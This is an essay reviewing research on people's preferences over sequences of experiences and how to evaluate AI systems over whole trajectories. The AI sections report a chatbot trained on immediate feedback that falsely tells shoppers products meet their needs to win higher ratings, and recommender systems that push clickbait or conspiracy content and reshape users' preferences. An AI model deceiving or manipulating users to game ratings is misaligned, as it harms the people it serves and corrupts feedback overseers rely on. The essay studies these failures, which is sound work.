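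The students in the cold-water experiment may have chosen the longer trial by mistake, because they misremembered it as less bad. If so, they wanted less pain, and a record of each moment would have served them better than their memories. But Carol Varey and Kahneman found that people also preferred decreasing discomfort when it meant more discomfort overall, and memory can't explain this because they were judging descriptions of experiences they had never had. People may really want things to end well and be willing to accept more discomfort for it, or they may neglect duration when they look ahead as well as when they look back.

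A gentler ending could also benefit a patient later. If she remembers the procedure as bearable, she may dread the next one less and be more willing to have it. Someone who scores only the procedure itself will miss these benefits because they come afterward.

### Three snacks at once

Some experiments suggest that people should judge single moments instead of whole sequences, although the findings so far might suggest the reverse. Read and Loewenstein describe a 1990 study in which Itamar Simonson let people choose a snack for each of three days. When they chose all three in advance, 64 percent picked three different snacks, compared with only 9 percent when they chose each snack on the day.

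Read and Loewenstein repeated this with 378 students in 16 classes, who chose among six snacks, including Snickers bars, tortilla chips and peanuts. Students who chose in advance for three weekly classes picked 2.27 kinds on average, compared with 1.61 for those who chose week by week. At the second and third classes, the researchers asked students who had chosen in advance whether they would now prefer something else. Of the 84 who gave complete answers, 37 would have changed at least one snack, and 31 of those would have ended up with less variety. With six snacks to choose from, random changes would usually have given them more variety.

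This tendency to plan more variety than one later wants is called *diversification bias*. Read and Loewenstein tested several explanations that wouldn't make it a mistake. If students chose variety because they weren't sure what they liked, tasting all the snacks first should have reduced the bias, but it didn't. Reminding students who chose week by week of their earlier choices made no difference either, which suggests they didn't choose less variety because they had forgotten what they had eaten.

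Two other explanations had more support. One is that people imagine the occasions as closer together than they are. Among students who chose two of one snack and one of another in advance, 65 percent put the odd one in the middle, as though they would still be tired of the first snack a week later. Only 28 percent of those who chose week by week had that order. The other is that people treat choices they make together as a set that should be varied. Read and Loewenstein tested this on 38 children at Halloween. All 13 children who took two chocolate bars at one house chose two different kinds. Of the 25 who took one bar at each of two neighbouring houses, less than a minute apart, only 12 did.

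The children left with two chocolate bars either way, and it is hard to believe that they wanted variety from one house but not from two, so the way the question was asked seems to have produced the preference. The classroom results are less conclusive. A student who asks for a Snickers bar for the third week running has shown that she likes it best that day, but not that she would rather have had three identical snacks than three different ones. The self-torturer also preferred each step when he came to it. If Read and Loewenstein had asked the students at the end which three weeks of snacks they would choose to have again, we would know whether the advance plans or the later choices were mistakes.

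In the same experiment, some students chose the first snack and then predicted what they would choose in the next two classes, without being bound by their predictions. They predicted 1.90 kinds of snack on average and went on to choose 1.94. Read and Loewenstein think the predictions worked as plans. Asking people about a sequence may therefore change what they later choose, so an evaluator who surveys them at the start can't assume that the survey left their preferences unchanged.

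### Tickets for two families

In Machina's example, the mother tosses a coin for a treat and then refuses to toss it again. *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments on what people do in a similar position. At a university in San Diego, 702 participants divided lottery tickets between two poor families in Kenya, and the family with the winning ticket received a real donation of \$10.

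Each lottery had 20 tickets. A computer assigned ten of them, giving for example eight to family A and two to family B, and the subject assigned the other ten. When subjects chose before the draw, most choices evened out the families' chances, in this case by giving two tickets to A and eight to B. Other subjects assigned their ten tickets after learning that one of the ten had won, but not which one. Their most common choice was to give five to each family. Choices that evened out the overall number of tickets were 34 percentage points less common in this second group.

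In some rounds, subjects divided their tickets before the draw and then got an unexpected chance to revise the division when one of their own tickets had won. The most common pattern was to even out the totals first and then switch to five and five. Both decisions look fair, but together they give A a 65 percent chance of winning, 40 percent from the computer's tickets and 25 percent from the subject's, although the subject began by trying to give each family 50 percent.

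Andreoni and colleagues tested in two ways whether these people simply change their minds, as Tom did about his £100. First, they let people who had seen their own tendency to switch choose whether to bind themselves to their first division. Roughly 40 percent preferred to be bound and 30 percent preferred to stay free, but those who tended to switch were especially likely to want to stay free. Second, they asked people to say in advance what should happen if one of their own tickets won, and many still chose an even split.

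Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude is a steady preference for a simple rule, something like dividing equally whatever is left to divide after a chance event. They don't try to settle whether people who follow the rule would accept A's 65 percent chance or just hadn't calculated it. An evaluator needs to know, because people who would accept it got what they wanted at both steps, while people who wanted equal chances over the whole procedure undermined their first decision with their second.

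### How the question changes the answer

Most studies of improving sequences ask people to choose between a rising series and a falling one, or to rate them. Frederick and Loewenstein wondered whether this drew attention to the slope. They asked 100 people waiting for jury duty in Pittsburgh to imagine spreading 30 massages, 30 films and 30 severe headaches over eight years. About 47 percent of the sequences were roughly flat, 27 percent got worse and 26 percent got better. The results were similar for 90 students who spread 20 events over five years. When people build a sequence themselves, they can easily see that more headaches in one year mean fewer in another, and many divide the total evenly among the years.

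The results differed again when people had to name a price. At Princeton, 181 students imagined that one laboratory would pay them \$2,000 now and \$1,000 in a year for taking part in a study. A second laboratory would pay \$1,000 now, and the students had to say what later payment would make its offer equally good. Anyone who liked rising payments for their own sake should have accepted less than \$2,000. Only four students did, and the average answer was \$2,711.

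Frederick and Loewenstein asked 242 people waiting for fireworks in Boston about eating three ounces of ketchup for money. Of those asked to choose a date, 81 percent wanted to eat it that day, presumably to get it over with. Of those asked to name a price for each date, only 14 percent wanted less money to eat it that day than to eat it later. Both groups gave sensible answers, and an evaluator who saw only one set would have no reason to doubt it.

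People's preferences also depend on the length of the period they have in mind. Loewenstein and Prelec asked museum visitors when they would use two coupons for fancy dinners. Those with no deadline said they would use the second after 13 weeks on average, while those who had to use both within two years said 31 weeks. A deadline can't make it better to wait longer, but it apparently led people to consider a longer period over which to spread the dinners. If preferences about a trajectory depend on where it ends, an evaluator who sets the period influences what people want from it.

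Frederick and Loewenstein conclude that people have several motives at once, such as looking forward to things, avoiding risk and treating each year equally, and that different questions bring out different motives. This explanation seems better than calling the preferences unreal. A woman can sincerely want to save the best dinner for last and also think it foolish to pay extra to wait. To find out what she wants overall, we would have to point out the conflict to her and see how she resolves it.

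Frederick and Loewenstein asked 140 Princeton students both which order of a French and a Greek dinner they preferred and which order they would pay more for. In an earlier study that put these questions to separate groups, 51 percent preferred to have the French dinner last, but only 37 percent would have paid more for that order. When the same students answered both questions, 131 of the 140 gave the same answer to each, and about two thirds preferred to have the French dinner first. The order of the questions still had some influence. Of the students whose first question was about payment, 76 percent would have paid more to have the French dinner first, compared with 56 percent of the others.

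This is weak evidence against a preference for improvement, because thinking about money may have distracted the students from what they would enjoy. In a 1999 study by Christopher Hsee, people compared two series of four dinners, one rising in value from \$20 to \$50 and the other falling from \$50 to \$20. The falling series was worth \$10 more in total. Although 68 percent predicted that they would enjoy the rising series more, 51 percent chose the falling one. At least some people therefore chose what they expected to enjoy less, so we can't assume that the students' answer about money reflects their considered preference.

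A better experiment would let people choose a sequence, live through it, compare their ratings of each part with their judgement of the whole, and then say which they stand by. In the dinner studies, people only choose. The cold-water experiment goes further, but it lasts a few minutes and doesn't show the students that the trial they chose contained the other one. We also can't learn much from these studies about preferences for finishing a book or keeping a promise, which researchers can't test by offering snacks. Loewenstein and Prelec acknowledge that they didn't find out whether people would stick to an improving sequence if they could change it along the way, for example by going to the French restaurant on the night planned for the Greek one.

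## Immediate ratings, hindsight and changing preferences in AI systems

A woman asks an AI assistant to plan a ten-day trip and rates each booking out of ten as it comes in. Her ratings average 8, but when she gets home she gives the trip a 4. Perhaps she learned something after the bookings were made, such as that the hotel was above a nightclub. Perhaps her tastes changed, and by the second week she no longer cared for museums. Or perhaps she had wanted the trip to build up to the best city, and the assistant put it first. Only the last explanation involves a temporally extended preference, but we can't tell which is right from the ratings alone.

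### Advice that pleases at the time

Developers often train chatbots by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare a chatbot's answers and the chatbot learns to produce the kind they prefer. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) suspected that this method goes wrong when an answer's value depends on what happens later. Someone who rates the answer immediately has to predict its consequences, and the answer itself influences that prediction. A chatbot can therefore get better ratings by making people too hopeful about the consequences.

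They tested this in a simulated shop. Each customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could choose among three products. The chatbot had a full table of the products' features, but the customer had to ask it for them. A customer who bought nothing got a utility of 0, and one who bought an unsuitable product got −1. A customer who bought a suitable product got the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price they paid, so paying \$1,000 when another suitable television cost \$800 was worth 0.8.

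All the training feedback came from a large language model, which played the customers and judged which of two conversations had served them better. In one version it judged right after the customer's decision. In the other it first learned how the purchase had turned out, which Liang and colleagues call *hindsight*. Satisfaction rose during training in both versions, but utility rose only with hindsight and fell below zero with immediate feedback. In one example, none of the televisions had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback stated that two did, while the one trained with hindsight correctly stated that none did.

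Liang and colleagues then ran an online study with 200 people, each of whom consulted one of the two chatbots. Participants decided whether to buy and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated their long-term satisfaction. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers used returns to measure regret.

| Chatbot trained with | First rating | Second rating | Average utility | Regret rate |
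|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings alone gave no reason to prefer the second chatbot. Among people who used the first chatbot, these ratings did not correlate significantly with utility.

Missing information is by far the best explanation of the drop from 3.74 to 2.65. The researchers assigned the requirements, so participants had no tastes of their own to revise between the two ratings, and a single purchase leaves little room for preferences about order. The wording of the question also changed, but the second chatbot's ratings didn't fall. Good news about the products could have hidden a small effect of the wording there.

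In their theoretical analysis, Liang and colleagues define the user's utility as a discounted sum of rewards. Immediate ratings can therefore be badly wrong even for someone whose preferences step scores could fully capture. The study is good evidence against trusting those ratings, but it gives no evidence that people care about how a trajectory goes as a whole.

The simulated consequences used in training could be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems, as long as the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, because the chatbot then gains nothing by exaggerating. They concede that a simple simulation may not be enough for a process with many stages.

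Recommender systems can have a similar problem. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* models a viewer who enjoys clickbait at first but then loses trust in the recommendations and gets less out of them. A system that looks one step ahead always recommends clickbait, but one that adds up rewards over a longer period doesn't. According to the paper, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer periods. The viewer's score at each step is accurate, and the shortsighted system goes wrong because it leaves out the later scores.

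### Rating turns, endings and whole runs

Judging an assistant's individual replies is difficult, even without considering the conversation as a whole. In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how well automatic judges could predict the ratings that 90 people had given to 6,474 replies while planning recipes, gifts, trips and courses of study. The best judge was a language model that had a summary of what each person had liked before, and its scores correlated at only 0.36 with the person's own. Language models without such a summary reached 0.21 at most, while reusing a rating from the same person's history reached 0.33.

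If a developer replaces users with a model and averages its scores, the result may therefore differ greatly from what the users thought of each reply. Wang and colleagues prefer to rate replies because a few of them can decide how someone feels about a conversation, and a single rating at the end doesn't show which ones. That is a good reason if the aim is to fix bad replies. To find out whether ratings of replies leave out something people care about, we would also need the same people's ratings of whole conversations, which the main evaluation doesn't use.

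Even a rating of one reply may reflect the conversation so far. Someone who gets the same gift suggestion for the third time will probably mark it down, though it was fine the first time. Other qualities are impossible to judge from one reply. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* gives the example of an assistant that changes its position. Withdrawing an objection to a user's plan is reasonable if she has just given the assistant new evidence, but not if she has only repeated herself more angrily. The assistant could use the same words in both cases, so an evaluator has to read what came before them.

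Two recent papers do score whole runs of an AI system, but with formulas. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Alignment in Time*, start from the peak-end findings about people and propose a scheduler that shifts computing effort towards repairing bad moments and improving endings. They define the quality of a run of $T$ turns as

$$Q = w_p \max(q_1, \ldots, q_T) + w_e \,\frac{q_{T-1} + q_T}{2}$$

where $q_t$ is the quality of turn $t$ and $w_p$ and $w_e$ are weights. In 20 trials of eight turns each, with small language models, their scheduler raised average quality by 0.08 and "reuse probability" by 0.06 compared with a simpler scheduler that also favoured peaks and endings.

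The reuse probability is a calculated score, so these results don't show whether anyone would use the system again. The formula is also a strange version of the peak-end rule, because its peak is the best moment, whereas in the studies of pain it was the worst. If both weights are 0.5, a run with a quality of 0.8 at every turn scores 0.8, and it still scores 0.8 if quality drops to 0.1 on the fourth turn. That drop can affect the result only through a separate frustration score, which Shi and DiFranzo subtract.

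Their approach would also need testing on users, because in Alaybek and colleagues' results a plain average predicted overall ratings about as well as the peak and end did. Even if users did judge by endings, a system that focused on its last few turns might be judged more favorably without producing a better result, as the longer trial was in the cold-water experiment.

Tests of AI agents on tasks with many steps usually record only whether the agent succeeded. In the tests Diaz (2026) examined in *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation*, this left about 75 percent of comparisons between two agents tied. He reduced the ties to about 35 percent by also comparing how soon each agent made progress.

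Averaging success and speed separately can be misleading. In one of his examples, agent A completes all five tasks in an average of 7.2 steps, and agent B completes four of them in an average of 7.75. A looks better on both measures, yet B is faster on every task it completes. A's average is low partly because it includes a quick success on the task that B failed.

Diaz therefore compares agents task by task. One of his rules looks at every level of progress, asks which agent reached it first, and prefers the agent that wins more of the levels, weighted by their size. Suppose three agents work on a task with three equal parts and finish them after the following numbers of steps:

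| Agent | First part | Second part | Third part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 8 |

A beats B on the first two parts, B beats C on the first and third, and C beats A on the second and third. The rule therefore ranks A above B, B above C and C above A, much as majority voting did in the committee with different discount factors. In practice, Diaz combines comparisons from many tasks in a statistical model that gives each agent one overall score, so the final ranking has no loop. Another of his rules, which gives priority to finishing the whole task, would rank B first, then C, then A.

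The choice between these rules should depend on the user. Someone who can use a half-finished report has reason to care about the early parts, while someone who needs the complete report by noon doesn't. Diaz assumes that sooner is better for everyone, which is sensible for most of these tasks but wouldn't suit the diner who wants dessert last. His method evaluates the whole trajectory, but only for how quickly the agent makes progress.

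### When the system changes the judge

Hindsight looks clearly better than immediate feedback in the shop study, where customers still wanted an 8K television when they gave their second rating. But a system that talks to someone for months could change what she wants, and she would then judge the system by standards it had helped to create.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* has an example about a man called Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a system shows them to him anyway, he becomes a believer and wants more. Before the change he values each exposure at −100, and afterwards at 100. Suppose that being left alone is worth 0 to him and that the system shows him conspiracy theories on three days:

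| By whose standards | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |
| Bob on each day | −100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Bob at the end | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |

The hindsight verdict is the most favourable of the three. A system trained on it would be rewarded for converting Bob even if it had only one day. The paper compares standard training from human feedback to the last row, because people judge answers after receiving them. It compares recommender systems to the middle row, because they count clicks as they happen.

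Using Bob's original standards would protect him here. But if he had been a believer when the system learned his preferences, the system would keep him one, even if he later began to have doubts. In another example, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate a poet's life. An assistant that served only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

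The paper compares eight ways of choosing whose standards count, and finds that each either rewards influence people may not want or is too cautious to be useful. The most cautious one lets the system act only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as having no system. In Bob's case, the system would have to do nothing. That seems right for Bob, but many people use educational and therapeutic chatbots because they want to change.

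We can't tell from the numbers alone which kind of case this is. Suppose a friend takes Bob to three operas. Bob expects to hate them all but falls in love with opera on the first night. The same table could describe his evenings, and few people would think the friend had wronged him. To tell the cases apart, we would have to know how the change came about, for instance whether it depended on deceiving him.

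The model also does not separate new tastes from new beliefs, since it treats both as parts of Bob's "cognitive state". If he watches the videos only because he now believes they are true, good evidence might change his mind back. His problem would then be more like that of the customer who thought her television had 8K resolution.

### Answers that change by themselves

People also change their answers when no system is trying to influence them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 such choices, and six of them came up twice in every session. Among the 404 people who validly completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks, answers to the same question changed 6 to 20 percent of the time on average.

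The answers were steadiest when seven of the patients' eight characteristics favoured the same patient, and changed more when the considerations were more evenly balanced. The descriptions were the same each time, so participants hadn't learned anything new about the patients. If an AI system's users reverse a tenth of their earlier verdicts on difficult questions, we therefore can't conclude that the system changed their values or that they now know better.

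Some participants based their choices on fewer characteristics as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case their later answers deserve more trust, or they may have been tired, in which case the earlier ones do. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons. They also point out that their participants were laypeople making hypothetical decisions over several days, so real changes of moral view over several years could be much larger.

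When someone really has changed, it is hard to say which of her selves should judge her choices. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2021) discusses a person deciding whether to adopt a child. This person would now rather spend time with friends and help run an evening club, but would care more about the child after adopting. Pettigrew proposes taking a weighted average of how past, present and future selves value each option.

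Suppose a woman's past and present selves value adopting a child at 4, and the parent she would become values it at 10. If she doesn't adopt, all her selves value her life at 7. With equal weights, adopting is worth $(4 + 4 + 10)/3 = 6$, so she should not adopt. If the future self gets 60 percent of the weight and the other two get 20 percent each, adopting is worth $0.8 + 0.8 + 6 = 7.6$, so she should. Pettigrew doesn't specify the weights, and asks whether past selves must count at all and whether some selves deserve more weight than others.

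Judging satisfaction purely in hindsight puts all the weight on a person's last self. But putting any weight on future selves gives a system that can influence people some reason to create selves that are easy to please, unless the weight also depends on how those selves came about. Pettigrew describes a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to get someone to adopt a child. When the new parent learns of this, she is glad, because she now loves her child. The "as judged by themselves" test allows an influence if the people affected approve of it afterwards, so it allows the government's methods, even though they seem incompatible with her autonomy. Asking which preferences she would prefer to have doesn't help either, since she will probably want to keep the ones she has now.

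Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose combining a hindsight verdict with limits on influence. Their condition of *reflective endorsement* is

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\, \theta_T) \le \varepsilon$$

where $\theta_T$ stands for the person's preferences at the end, $D_{\text{refl}}$ measures how dissatisfied she then is with the trajectory $\tau$, and $\varepsilon$ is the most dissatisfaction they would allow. Bob the believer is perfectly satisfied, so the system that converted him would pass. Kanwal and Tran therefore also limit how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences from where they would have been under some baseline. A further condition requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences shouldn't be expected to grow, and the system that showed Bob false theories would presumably fail it.

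Kanwal and Tran present no data for their proposal and leave open how to measure dissatisfaction, where to set the limits on influence and which baseline to use. These limits would treat Bob's sudden love of opera like his conversion, unless the baseline allowed for that kind of change. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right baseline for an educational system might be a human tutor.

When the evaluator asks also matters. A man learning the violin may regret it after three months and be grateful after three years, so a system could look better or worse depending on when the evaluator asks him.

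### Telling the causes apart

To find out why the traveller rated her bookings 8 and her trip 4, we would have to question her before she left. We could describe two complete trips, with the same days in different orders and everything she would want to know about the hotels, and ask which she prefers. If she prefers one, her preference is about the trip as a whole, because she has learned nothing new between the descriptions and her tastes have had no time to change. The experiments with the French and lobster dinners used roughly this method. None of the studies of AI systems described here used it, so they can't show how often such preferences explain a low final rating.

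We could test the effect of missing information by telling half of a group of travellers about the nightclub before they rate the hotel. If they rate it lower than the others do, the information makes the difference. The shop study comes close to this, since buyers rated their satisfaction before and after learning the facts. It can identify the effect of information partly because the researchers fixed what each customer wanted, but this also means it can't show what happens when people's wants change.

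To detect a change of taste, we could ask the traveller to choose between the same fully described museums and beaches before and after the trip, asking each question twice in each session. If her answers differ no more between the sessions than within them, we have no good evidence that her tastes changed. Keswani and colleagues' repeated questions can show this kind of instability, but not its cause. To find out whether the assistant caused a change, we would also need a similar group of travellers who planned their trips without it.

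Even a clear result from that comparison wouldn't settle whose ratings to use. If the assistant has turned someone who loved museums into someone who prefers beaches, her old and new selves will disagree about whether she had a good trip, even if both are well informed and quite certain.
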